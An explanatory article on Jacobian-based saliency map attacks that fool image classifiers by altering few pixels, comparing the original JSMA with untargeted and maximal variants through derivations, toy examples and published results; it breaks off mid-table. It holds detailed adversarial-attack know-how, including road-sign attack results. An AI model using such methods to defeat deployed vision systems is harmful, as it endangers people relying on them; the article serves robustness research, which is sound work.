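# Refined Jacobian saliency map attacks: untargeted, maximal, weighted and Taylor variants

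## The original attack and its pairwise search

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes an image classifier mislabel an image by changing a small number of its pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and tested it on handwritten digits. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, credit it as the first attack designed to keep the number of altered input values low. Several later refinements keep the 2015 search loop and mostly change how it ranks pixels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, praise the method's pixel-level control, but they write that few people use it because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of pixels.

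### From pixels to class scores

A digital image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, its components. A grey pixel contributes one component and a colour pixel three, and most experiments scale them to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). From the components the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit Z. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into class probabilities F, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one:

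$$F_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

An adversarial example is an input close to an ordinary one that the classifier gets wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, such as making a 0 be classified as a 7, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the untargeted attack as weaker, a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result. The 2015 version of JSMA is targeted and requires the attacker to know the network's architecture and trained weights, but not its training data.

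The attacker chooses what counts as "close". JSMA uses the L0 distance, which counts the components that differ between the original and altered inputs and ignores how much each one changed. The usual alternatives are the Euclidean distance (L2), which stays small when many components change a little, and the largest change to any single component (L∞), which doesn't limit how many components change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this kind measures perceptual similarity perfectly, so the choice has to depend on what the attacker can do. Papernot and colleagues have malware in mind, since an executable file is harder to alter than an image and an attack that changes fewer features is easier to carry out. The motivation is looser for images. Combey and colleagues mention raindrops that glint on a stop sign, or scattered flowers in a crop field that lead a drone to spray pesticide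 in the wrong place.

In colour images, JSMA treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel as separate components, so a pixel that changes in all three adds 3 to the L0 distance. Carlini and Wagner count it once, because they think it makes little sense for an attacker to be able to change one colour of a pixel but not the others. The L0 distances that different papers report for the same change to a colour image can therefore differ by a factor of up to three.

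The attack takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input component. For a 28 × 28 grey image and ten classes, the table has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, each the rate at which one class score changes as one component increases. Earlier attacks mostly used the gradient of the training loss, which combines the classes into a single quantity. JSMA depends on the Jacobian keeping each class's response separate.

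Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-input network trained to compute the logical AND of its inputs, each rounded to the nearest whole number. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both inputs round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0, so changing one component by 0.06 produces an error. The derivative with respect to that component spikes in this region and is close to zero around (1, 0), so an attacker who computes the derivatives first can see where a small change will have a large effect instead of searching blindly.

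### The saliency map

A saliency map gives each component a score for how useful changing it would be. Write t for the target class. Two quantities matter for component i:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The first is the effect of raising the component on the target class, and the second is its effect on all the other classes added together. (The 2015 paper writes the map with probabilities, but its experiments use logits, because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme.) The score is

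$$S_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha_i \beta_i & \text{when } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \beta_i \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

A component scores zero unless raising it raises the target and does not raise the sum of the others. Otherwise, its score is the product of the sizes of the two effects (the minus sign only makes the result positive). Papernot and colleagues describe a high score as a large rise in the target, a large fall in the others, or both. That description is slightly too broad, because the product favours components that do some of each. A component with α = 10 and β = −0.01 scores 0.1, while one with α = 1 and β = −1 scores 1.

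To darken pixels, an attacker reverses both sign conditions in this map. Lowering a component helps when α is negative and β is positive, so the score becomes |α| · β.

The test is too strict when applied to one component at a time. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attribute this to β, the summed derivative over the non-target classes, which often has the wrong sign. The logits need not trade off against one another, so brightening a pixel can easily raise the target's logit and several of the others at once. With ten classes, a pixel passes only if the target's derivative is positive and the other nine sum to a negative number, and few pixels meet both conditions.

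JSMA gets round this by scoring pairs. For components p and q, it adds the two α values and the two β values, applies the same sign test to the sums, and multiplies their magnitudes. Papernot and colleagues give an example. One pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and fails because the other classes rise very slightly. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, and fails because the target falls a little. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which passes with a score of 26.55. In the expanded product, the first pixel's effect on the target times the second pixel's effect on the other classes contributes 30, and the remaining terms subtract about 3.5. The pair rule can thus select two components that the single-component rule would reject, when one mainly raises the target and the other mainly lowers the other classes.

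The search could in principle extend to triples. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups but don't pursue them because of the computation required. A 784-pixel image already has 306,936 pairs.

### The loop, and one turn of it by hand

The attack starts from the original image, with every pixel in the search domain, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
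2. Score all pairs of components still in the search domain and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Raise both components by a fixed step θ. With θ = 1 this sends them straight to the maximum, which is what "saturating" a pixel means.
4. Remove the saturated components from the search domain and ask the classifier for its new label.

The loop succeeds when the label equals the target. It fails when the search domain is empty or the attack has used up its distortion budget, the largest share of components it may change. The search is greedy, so it takes the best pair available at each step and never undoes a choice. In their own pseudocode for the pair search, Combey and colleagues also exclude from the start any component already at its maximum, since it can't be raised further.

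A toy classifier with three input components and three classes illustrates this. Its logits are linear in the components, so the derivatives are the same everywhere. The current logits are 3, 1 and 0, which give softmax probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier predicts class 1, and the attacker wants class 2.

| Component | Value now | Effect on Z of class 1 | Effect on Z of class 2 (target) | Effect on Z of class 3 | α | β | Score alone |
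|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |

Only component 3 passes the test by itself. The pairs look different:

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |

The search selects the two components that each scored zero alone. Saturating them raises component 1 by 0.8 and component 2 by 0.6. The logit of class 1 changes by −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6, that of class 2 by 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, and that of class 3 by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The new logits are 0.4, 2.8 and 1.0, and the probabilities are 7%, 80% and 13%. The classifier now predicts class 2, and the attack stops after one iteration with an L0 distance of 2.

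A search over single components would have failed on this input. It would have saturated component 3, reached logits of 2.6, 1.2 and −0.4, which still give class 1, and then found no other component to raise. In a real network the derivatives change as the image changes, so the loop recomputes the Jacobian each time, and a component that fails now may pass later. These changes also make the scores only a guide, because a derivative describes a tiny step and saturating a dark pixel is a very large one.

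### The 2015 experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grey images of the digits 0 to 9. They trained a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on 60,000 images. They first attacked ten images, one per digit, with no limit on the number of changes. The attack made the network classify each digit as each of the other nine, succeeding in all 90 cases whether it raised or lowered pixel values. They also ran it on a blank image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it switched on formed a recognisable digit, which is decent evidence that the map picks out features the network associates with a class.

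The much larger main run used three sets of 10,000 images, from the training, validation and test data, and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 attacks. The attack could only increase pixel values, with θ = 1, and could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. Each iteration changes two pixels, so this limit allows 56 iterations, or 112 pixels. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of cases. The successful images had 4.02% of their pixels changed on average, or about 32 out of 784, and the three sets gave almost identical results. Generating an image took less than a second.

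Both settings came from trial runs. Beyond 14.5% the success rate hardly rose, and a smaller θ made the attack alter more pixels. However, Wiyatno and Xu note, from what they describe as anecdotal evidence, that smaller steps on handwritten digits give images that are closer to the original in Euclidean distance and less noticeable to people.

Papernot and colleagues asked participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to identify the digits. They correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of the pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The paper concludes that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study only measured whether people could still tell which digit it was, and the altered images have visible bright speckles.

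Lowering pixels succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks, compared with 97.10% for raising them. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information on which to base any classification. Most of an MNIST image is also black background, and a pixel at 0 cannot go lower, so the attacker has far fewer pixels to work with, which may contribute to the lower success rate. The average distortion of the successful images was slightly smaller, at 3.62%, but this does not count in favour of lowering because the average leaves out the hard cases where the attack failed.

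The 97% figure also depends a good deal on the network attacked, so a success rate for JSMA means little unless the network is specified. In 2020, Combey and colleagues ran the original attack with the same budget on a better-trained LeNet-5, with 99.98% accuracy on the training images and 99.49% on the test images. Success on the test set fell to 87.34%, and the mean number of changed pixels rose to 44.63. They then trained a weaker network, with accuracies of 99.34% and 98.94%, and the attack succeeded on 96.7% of the first 1,000 test images. The 2015 paper reports accuracies of 98.93% for training and 99.41% for test, which is odd because networks normally do better on their training images. The two numbers may have been swapped by accident, though this is a guess. If they were, the 2015 network had nearly the same accuracies as the weaker 2020 network, and similar success rates (97.1%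 and 96.7%) would be expected.

### Three measures

Comparisons between JSMA and its successors rest on success rate, mean L0 distance and running time.

The success rate is the percentage of attacks that reach their goal before the budget runs out. It depends on which images and target classes are counted. Combey and colleagues attack only images that the classifier initially labels correctly. This matters most for untargeted attacks, because an image the classifier already gets wrong would count as a success without any changes. For targeted attacks, Papernot and colleagues average over all nine wrong classes, whereas Wiyatno and Xu count only the target that their attack reached in the fewest iterations for each image, which makes the attack look considerably better.

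The mean L0 distance is the average number of changed components over the successful attacks. Papernot and colleagues also give the average over all attempts, 4.44% of pixels against 4.02% for successes, but later papers mostly report successes alone. This can be misleading, as the comparison between raising and lowering showed. It can also make a good attack look worse, because succeeding on a few more difficult images near the limit on changed components raises the attack's average. A lower mean L0 is clear evidence of improvement only when the success rate is at least as high. Because JSMA with θ = 1 changes two components per iteration and never revisits them, the L0 distance is twice the number of iterations.

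Running time is the time an attack takes on a given set of images and targets. It depends on the hardware and on whether the attack processes images one at a time or in batches, so times are comparable only if they come from the same machine and set-up.

### What the 2015 attack holds fixed

JSMA requires the attacker to choose one target class before the search begins, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. In the 2015 experiment, the digits 1 and 7 were hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong may therefore use up the whole budget on a poorly chosen target. Each run also either only raises pixel values or only lowers them, even when a mixture would reach the target sooner.

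The remaining fixed choice is in β, which sums the derivatives of all non-target classes, weighting each class equally regardless of its probability. In the toy example, component 1 strongly raises the target and lowers class 1, the class the attacker has to beat. It scores zero on its own only because it also raises class 3, to which the classifier assigns a probability of 4%.

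## Taking derivatives of logits or of probabilities

JSMA can use derivatives of the logits Z or of the probabilities F that the softmax computes from them. Papernot and colleagues used logits for the digit experiments but probabilities to attack networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence in which a second network learns from the class probabilities of a first one. Carlini and Wagner, who confirmed this with them privately, treat the two versions as separate attacks called JSMA-Z and JSMA-F. The hyphen in these names is different from the minus sign in Wiyatno and Xu's names, which means that the attack lowers components. Below, JSMA+F raises components and JSMA−F lowers them.

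Papernot and colleagues say that the softmax's extreme derivatives make the map less accurate, and they attribute those derivatives to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. They report better results with logits but give no figures for the comparison. They also say that the map needs its two sign conditions because logits have no fixed total, so a rise in the target's logit does not force the others down. When the map uses probabilities instead, a rise in the target's probability must lower the combined probability of the other classes, which makes most of the map's definition redundant.

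### What follows from a fixed total

This is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental finding. The probabilities sum to one before and after any change to the image, so for each component the derivatives of all the class probabilities sum to zero:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = -\alpha_i$$

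The conditions α ≥ 0 and β ≤ 0 are now equivalent, and the score −αβ becomes α², the square of the target's derivative. For a pair p and q, the score is (α_p + α_q)². Among pairs with a positive sum, it is largest for the two components with the largest α. The attack can therefore make the same choice by sorting 784 numbers instead of scoring 306,936 pairs. To lower components, it picks the two with the most negative derivatives.

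The toy classifier from the previous section, with logits 3, 1 and 0 and class 2 as the target, has these derivatives when the map uses probabilities:

| Component | Effect on F of class 1 | Effect on F of class 2 (α) | Effect on F of class 3 | β | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.492 | 0.390 | 0.102 | −0.390 | 0.152 |
| 2 | −0.264 | 0.193 | 0.071 | −0.193 | 0.037 |
| 3 | −0.145 | 0.152 | −0.007 | −0.152 | 0.023 |

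All three components now pass on their own. The pair scores are 0.340 for components 1 and 2, 0.294 for 1 and 3, and 0.119 for 2 and 3, so the best pair consists of the two best single components. It is the same pair as with the logit map. A search over single components failed with logits, but here it does better than the pair search. Saturating component 1 alone gives logits of 2.2, 3.4 and 1.6, so the classifier predicts class 2 with a probability of 68% at an L0 distance of 1 instead of 2.

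The probability version doesn't need the full Jacobian either, only the derivatives of F_t. Nearly all classifiers are trained on the cross-entropy loss, which for label t equals −log F_t. Its derivative is −α/F_t, and F_t is the same for every component, so the loss gradient ranks the components in the same order as the saliency map. Earlier attacks followed the gradient of the training loss, so only the logit version of JSMA ranks pixels differently from them. JSMA+F is a greedy search along the loss gradient that changes two pixels at a time.

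Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found in practice that pairs were unnecessary. They took derivatives of a rescaled softmax, replaced the product with the difference α − β, and saw no loss of accuracy when they searched one pixel at a time. Their rule picks the pixel with the largest value of

$$2\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_p}$$

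where the sum runs over all ten classes. That sum is always zero, so the rule amounts to taking the largest derivative of the target's probability. They also report that the difference works slightly better than the product. In exact arithmetic the two choose the same pixel whenever any pixel has a positive derivative, so the gain probably comes from rounding or from steps at which no pixel qualifies and the product rule has to stop.

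The pair search has still shaped how the literature judges the attack. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner list both versions as failing on every image from ImageNet, a collection of much larger colour photographs, because scoring all the pairs takes too long. They add that success drops dramatically without pairs, but don't say for which version. The derivation gives no reason to expect this drop with probabilities, so the 0% they report for JSMA-F rests on an assumption about computing time, not a test of the attack. In 2025, Gao and colleagues still defined the original map with probabilities and both sign conditions. They criticise it for its quadratic complexity, but the map they define doesn't have that complexity.

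### How the softmax weights the rival classes

The derivative of a probability can be written in terms of logit derivatives, which shows how the two maps differ. The softmax formula gives

$$\log F_t = Z_t - \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

Differentiating the last term produces each class's logit derivative multiplied by that class's probability. Since the derivative of F_t is F_t times the derivative of log F_t,

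$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t\left[(1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The sum on the right is β with each rival class weighted by its probability. Combey and colleagues give the logarithmic form and use it to justify WJSMA, which applies these weights in the logit map. The probability version of JSMA already includes these weights, but it subtracts the weighted sum from the target's term, while WJSMA multiplies the two.

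Raising component 1 of the toy classifier changes the three logits at rates of −1, 3 and 2. Its unweighted β is 1, so the logit map scores it zero. But the weighted sum is negative, 0.844 × (−1) + 0.042 × 2 = −0.76, because class 1 is twenty times as likely as class 3. The bracket is then 0.886 × 3 + 0.76 = 3.42, and multiplying it by F_t = 0.114 gives the 0.390 in the table.

Carlini and Wagner object that the logit map treats all changes in logits as equally important, however little they affect the output. If a logit rises from −100 to −90, its class still has a probability of practically zero, while a drop in the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Yet the map would rule out a pixel that raises the target logit by 10 if it also raised the logit of the least likely class by 15. They find it "perhaps surprising" that the logit attack works at all on ordinary networks.

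The logit map, unlike the probability map, can also rank pixels differently in two networks that give the same probabilities for every image. This is because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, subtracting the value of component 1 from every logit in the toy network would not change its probabilities for any image, but the logit derivatives for component 1 would become −2, 2 and 1. Then α would be 2 and β would be −1, so the component's score would rise from 0 to 2.

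The same formula weakens Papernot and colleagues' objection to the softmax. In their examples, every class except the predicted one has a probability below one in a million, so the derivatives for any target are tiny. But the small factor F_t multiplies every component's derivative equally, so it doesn't change their order. It causes a problem only when the computer rounds the derivatives to zero, which squaring them in the score makes more likely. An attacker could avoid this by ranking components by the derivative of log F_t, which gives the same order without the small factor.

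The weighting does make the search overlook classes that have little probability so far. When one class holds nearly all the probability, the bracket reduces to the target's logit derivative minus that of the leading class. A component that also greatly raises a third class's logit therefore gets no penalty until that class has gained substantial probability. By then the attack has already made the change, and it never undoes one.

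### Measured differences

In 2018, Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on three sets of small images: the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing in the same 28 × 28 format) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes). The networks had been through distillation, which divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax during training. The temperature was 1, which Wiyatno and Xu treat as no defence. They attacked every test image that the network classified correctly, saturated the chosen pixels, and did not limit the number of iterations.

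The table gives the mean L0 distance. For targeted attacks, this mean covers only each image's easiest target. NT-JSMA, the untargeted variant, lowers the score of the true class, and M-JSMA picks the best pair over all classes and both directions.

| Attack | MNIST, F | MNIST, Z | Fashion-MNIST, F | Fashion-MNIST, Z | CIFAR-10, F | CIFAR-10, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA+ | 17.9 | 52.0 | 17.5 | 45.1 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
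| JSMA− | 16.9 | 44.5 | 32.3 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 54.3 |
| NT-JSMA+ | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| NT-JSMA− | 17.8 | 19.0 | 34.2 | 39.1 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

Targeted attacks changed 2.5 to 3 times as many components with logits as with probabilities. The Euclidean distance was also larger, at 5.19 with logits against 3.23 with probabilities for JSMA+ on MNIST. Failures don't explain these gaps, since all the attacks compared succeeded on at least 99.8% of images except JSMA−Z on MNIST (99.1%) and Fashion-MNIST (95.4%).

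The choice between logits and probabilities mattered far less for the untargeted attacks. Using logits raised the number of changes by 4% to 22% for NT-JSMA and by 9% to 35% for M-JSMA. This is probably because the targeted logit map gives the true class the same weight as the other eight classes in β, although it is the one the attacker has to beat. In NT-JSMA the true class has one of the two factors to itself, so the other classes can't dilute its influence even with logits.

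The threefold gap for targeted attacks is probably too large, because the logit figures look out of line with other measurements. On MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu's logit attack needed 52.0 changes to reach the easiest target. Combey and colleagues averaged 44.63 with the logit map over all nine targets, although a cap of 112 changes kept the hardest cases out of that average. Carlini and Wagner had also compared the two versions directly, on the first 1,000 test images and with no limit on changes:

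| Target class | MNIST, F | MNIST, Z | CIFAR-10, F | CIFAR-10, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 17 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Random | 45 | 56 | 110 | 58 |
| Hardest | 100 | 180 | 240 | 150 |

All success rates were 100% except for the logit attack on the hardest MNIST targets, which reached 98%. For the easiest MNIST target, the two studies report similar numbers of changes when using probabilities (17.9 and 17) but very different numbers when using logits (52.0 and 20). Both studies took their network design from the same earlier paper, and their networks had similar accuracy, so the architecture is an unlikely cause. The difference may come from the code or the distillation step.

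On CIFAR-10 the studies disagree even about which version is better. Carlini and Wagner found that probabilities needed more changes than logits for every kind of target, and almost twice as many for a random one. Their CIFAR-10 network badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones, and their easiest-target averages seem to include images it already got wrong, which need no changes. Including those images lowers the averages for both versions, so it can't explain the reversal. The short-sightedness described above might, since the attack has more chances to promote the wrong class when a network has several plausible rival classes, but that is a guess. The evidence for probabilities is fairly good on handwritten digits and mixed on colour images.

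Probabilities worked better than logits in a later test of untargeted attacks on colour images. In 2020 Combey and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to imitate a road-sign classifier, and made each attack change a fixed share of the components. With 1% changed, NT-JSMA fooled the imitation network on 75.3% of images using probabilities and on 65.9% using logits. The gap was much wider for M-JSMA, at 77% against 37%. With 5% changed, the figures were 98.5% and 96% for NT-JSMA, and 100% and 83.5% for M-JSMA.

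Defensive distillation at a temperature of 100 reverses the order, so logit attacks do better than probability attacks. The network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and once the temperature returns to 1, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that their derivatives round to zero. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, the probability attacks then succeeded on at most 5% of images, while every logit attack succeeded on at least 95.6%. Carlini and Wagner had reported that the logit attack fails on such networks too, and the conflict remains unexplained. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax makes the probability attack work again. In Carlini and Wagner's note on distillation, it then reached 96.4% success on MNIST, with 36.4 pixels changed on average.

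## Choosing the class and the direction automatically

Before running JSMA, the attacker has to choose which wrong class to target and whether to raise or lower pixel values. In 2018, Wiyatno and Xu published a non-targeted variant, NT-JSMA, which removes the need to choose a class, and a maximal variant, M-JSMA, which removes the need to choose either the class or the direction. Both variants accept any wrong label. Adaptive JSMA, from 2020, still targets a class the attacker chooses, but it picks the direction separately for each component.

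### Lowering the true class

Wiyatno and Xu point out that a handwritten 1 is hard to turn into anything except a 7. NT-JSMA does not need a target class because it lowers the score of the true class instead of raising that of a chosen one.

It keeps the loop and the pair search and applies the saliency map to the true class y. Let α now be the combined effect of a pair on the true class's score, and β its combined effect on the scores of all the other classes. The original map for raising components would here make the network more certain of the right answer, so NT-JSMA swaps it with the map for lowering them. When it raises components, it scores a pair as

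$$S_{pq} = \begin{cases} |\alpha|\,\beta & \text{when } \alpha < 0 \text{ and } \beta > 0 \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

When the attack lowers components, it requires α > 0 and β < 0. The loop ends as soon as the classifier predicts any class other than y.

In the toy classifier from the first section, with logits 3, 1 and 0 and class 1 as the true class, components 1 and 2 together have α = −4 and β = 3, for a score of 12. Components 1 and 3 score 2 × 4.5 = 9, and components 2 and 3 score zero because raising them would lower the other classes too. NT-JSMA therefore saturates components 1 and 2 and stops once the classifier predicts class 2, as the targeted attack on class 2 did.

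A targeted attack aimed at class 3 would have failed. Only the pair 1 and 2 passes the test for that target, with a score of 2, so the attack saturates the same two components. The network then outputs class 2, but the attack continues because its target is class 3. Only one component is left, so it can't form another pair, and it fails even though the network already misclassifies the image.

β still makes the swapped logit map strict. Raising component 2 lowers the logit of class 1, the true class, faster than raising any other component, and it narrows the gap between class 1 and both rivals. But component 2 scores zero on its own because the rivals' logits also fall a little. This problem disappears with probabilities, because then β = −α. NT-JSMA+F raises the two components that reduce the true class's probability fastest. These two also increase the usual training loss for the correct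 label the most.

### M-JSMA step by step

M-JSMA considers the raising and lowering versions of both the targeted and the untargeted attack, and in each iteration takes the best pair that any of them offers. It has two settings, a step size θ and a bound ε on how far any component may end up from its original value. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For every pair of components in the search domain and every class, including the true one, compute α (the pair's effect on that class) and β (its effect on all the other classes). Keep the pair and class with the highest value of −αβ. If no value is positive, give up.
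3. Work out the direction from the class and the sign of α, and move both components by θ in that direction.
4. Clip both components, so that they stay between 0 and 1 and within ε of their original values.
5. Remove a component from the search domain if it has reached 0 or 1, or if this move reversed its previous one. Record the direction of the move.
6. Stop if the classifier no longer predicts the true class.

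The loop also ends when fewer than two components remain or the attack reaches its iteration limit.

Unlike JSMA, M-JSMA has no separate check on the signs of α and β, because −αβ is positive exactly when the two have opposite signs, and that covers both saliency maps. The winning class and the sign of α then determine the direction:

| Class with the best score | α positive | α negative |
|---|---|---|
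| The true class | Lower both components | Raise both components |
| Any other class | Raise both components | Lower both components |

M-JSMA always moves both components in the same direction, so it can't raise one and lower the other in a single iteration, even when that would be the best change.

The clipping in step 4 sets the new value x′ of a component that started at x to

$$\min\{1,\; x + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \varepsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

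With ε = 1 this only keeps the component in the valid range. A smaller ε keeps any single pixel from changing too visibly.

The attack records past moves in a history vector (η in the pseudocode) to stop components from moving back and forth indefinitely. Each component can reverse direction only once. For example, if the attack raises a component from 0.5 to 0.6 and later chooses to lower it, it returns the component to 0.5 and then removes it from the search. With θ = 1 the history has no effect, because each chosen component goes straight to 0 or 1 and leaves the search domain anyway.

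The pseudocode has gaps that affect anyone writing their own version, as Combey and colleagues did because no code was available. It doesn't check whether a component can still move in the chosen direction. If a black pixel is in the best pair for lowering, clipping leaves it at 0 and step 5 removes it from the search domain, so the attack can't raise it later. The bound ε can cause a worse problem, an endless loop. A component that has reached a bound that lies between 0 and 1 stays in the search domain, and if both members of the best pair are in this position, the image doesn't change and the algorithm keeps choosing the same pair. Wiyatno and Xu's runs with ε = 0.5 and no iteration limit did finish, so their code presumably has a check that the pseudocode lacks.

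M-JSMA_F, the probability version, picks the pair and class with the largest combined derivative in absolute value, because β = −α for every class. The derivatives of all the classes sum to zero, so the true class has the largest absolute derivative whenever all the other classes respond in the opposite direction. For those pairs, M-JSMA_F gives the same scores as NT-JSMA and adds only the choice of direction.

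### One iteration in which the attacks disagree

On the toy classifier, M-JSMA, like the targeted attack, raises components 1 and 2. This changes if we add components 4 and 5 below, which are faint traces of ink that support class 1. The current logits are still 3, 1 and 0.

| Component | Value now | Effect on Z of class 1 (true) | Effect on Z of class 2 | Effect on Z of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
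| 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

There are now ten pairs and three classes, so M-JSMA computes 30 products. These are the four best pairs, with the direction that goes with each score:

| Pair | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 28, lower | 18, lower | 4, lower |
| 1 and 2 | 12, raise | 6, raise | 2, raise |
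| 1 and 3 | 9, raise | 3.5, raise | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 7.5, lower | 0.5, lower | 5, lower |

JSMA+ aimed at class 2 can only raise components, and the pair 1 and 2 still has the highest score. It therefore makes the same change as before and succeeds with an L0 distance of 2. M-JSMA instead lowers components 4 and 5. Both were already at 0.1, so the logits move only to 2.3, 1.3 and 0.1, and the classifier still predicts class 1. In the next iteration, M-JSMA raises components 1 and 2, which changes the logits to −0.3, 3.1 and 1.1, and it succeeds with an L0 distance of 4. The probability version makes the same two choices.

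Having more options doesn't guarantee that a greedy search will change fewer components. M-JSMA had every option that JSMA+ had but changed twice as many components here, because its score measures how fast the logits respond to a change and ignores how far the component can still move. If components 4 and 5 had started at 0.5 with the same logits, lowering them would have given −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 and ended the attack in one iteration. If they had started at 0, M-JSMA would have used an iteration without changing anything.

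### What the 2018 experiments found

Wiyatno and Xu tested the probability versions of the attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used ordinary networks instead of the distilled ones in the previous section, and these classified 99.53%, 92.38% and 84.53% of the test images correctly. They followed the same protocol as in that section, running each attack on every correctly classified test image with full steps (θ = 1, ε = 1) and no limit on iterations. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images, so failures don't distort the averages.

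| Attack | MNIST, L0 | MNIST, L2 | Fashion-MNIST, L0 | Fashion-MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L0 | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA+F, easiest target | 16.9 | 3.26 | 17.0 | 3.17 | 15.0 | 2.24 |
| JSMA−F, easiest target | 18.5 | 3.30 | 31.1 | 2.89 | 16.6 | 1.59 |
| NT-JSMA+F | 17.6 | 3.35 | 18.8 | 3.27 | 17.5 | 2.36 |
| NT-JSMA−F | 19.7 | 3.44 | 33.2 | 2.99 | 19.6 | 1.68 |
| M-JSMA_F | 14.9 | 3.04 | 18.7 | 3.42 | 17.4 | 2.16 |

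The extra freedom of M-JSMA_F helped mainly on MNIST, where it changed the fewest components, 12% fewer than JSMA+F and 15% fewer than NT-JSMA+F. It changed more components than JSMA+F on the other two datasets, 10% more on Fashion-MNIST and 16% more on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it changed only 0.1 fewer components than NT-JSMA+F.

This is probably because lowering components works poorly on those datasets. NT-JSMA−F needed 33.2 changes on Fashion-MNIST, against 18.8 for NT-JSMA+F, so an attack that sometimes lowers components will sometimes make a bad change, as in the toy example. This explanation is a guess, because Wiyatno and Xu don't report how often M-JSMA raised or lowered components.

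They read the Euclidean distances as strongly favouring the lowering attacks, which they attribute to most of the images having dark backgrounds. The figures support this reading on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the lowering attacks have slightly larger distances than the raising ones. A smaller distance there would have been surprising, since most ink on a digit is close to white, and lowering it to 0 is nearly as large a change as raising a black pixel to 1.

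Wiyatno and Xu also measured the entropy of the class probabilities for each altered image, which is high when the network is undecided. The targeted attacks left the network a little more confident in its wrong answer, with an average entropy on MNIST of 0.58 for JSMA+F, 0.62 for M-JSMA_F and 0.64 for NT-JSMA+F. All of these attacks stop as soon as they reach an acceptable label, so none is designed to make the network confident.

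#### What the easiest target costs

To reach the figures in the table's targeted rows, an attacker in practice has to run JSMA on each image against all nine wrong classes and keep the quickest success, because they can't know in advance which target will be easiest.

Wiyatno and Xu write that the untargeted attacks needed one or two more iterations than the targeted ones, but the averages they report differ by only 0.7 to 3.0 components, or at most 1.5 iterations. A single run of NT-JSMA therefore came close to the best of nine targeted runs, which is a better result than the table suggests.

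The work involved is quite different, though. The paper treats the L0 distance as its measure of speed and gives no times in seconds, but a rough count for MNIST is possible from the published loops:

| Attack | Iterations | Classes scored per pair | Pair scores in total |
|---|---|---|---|
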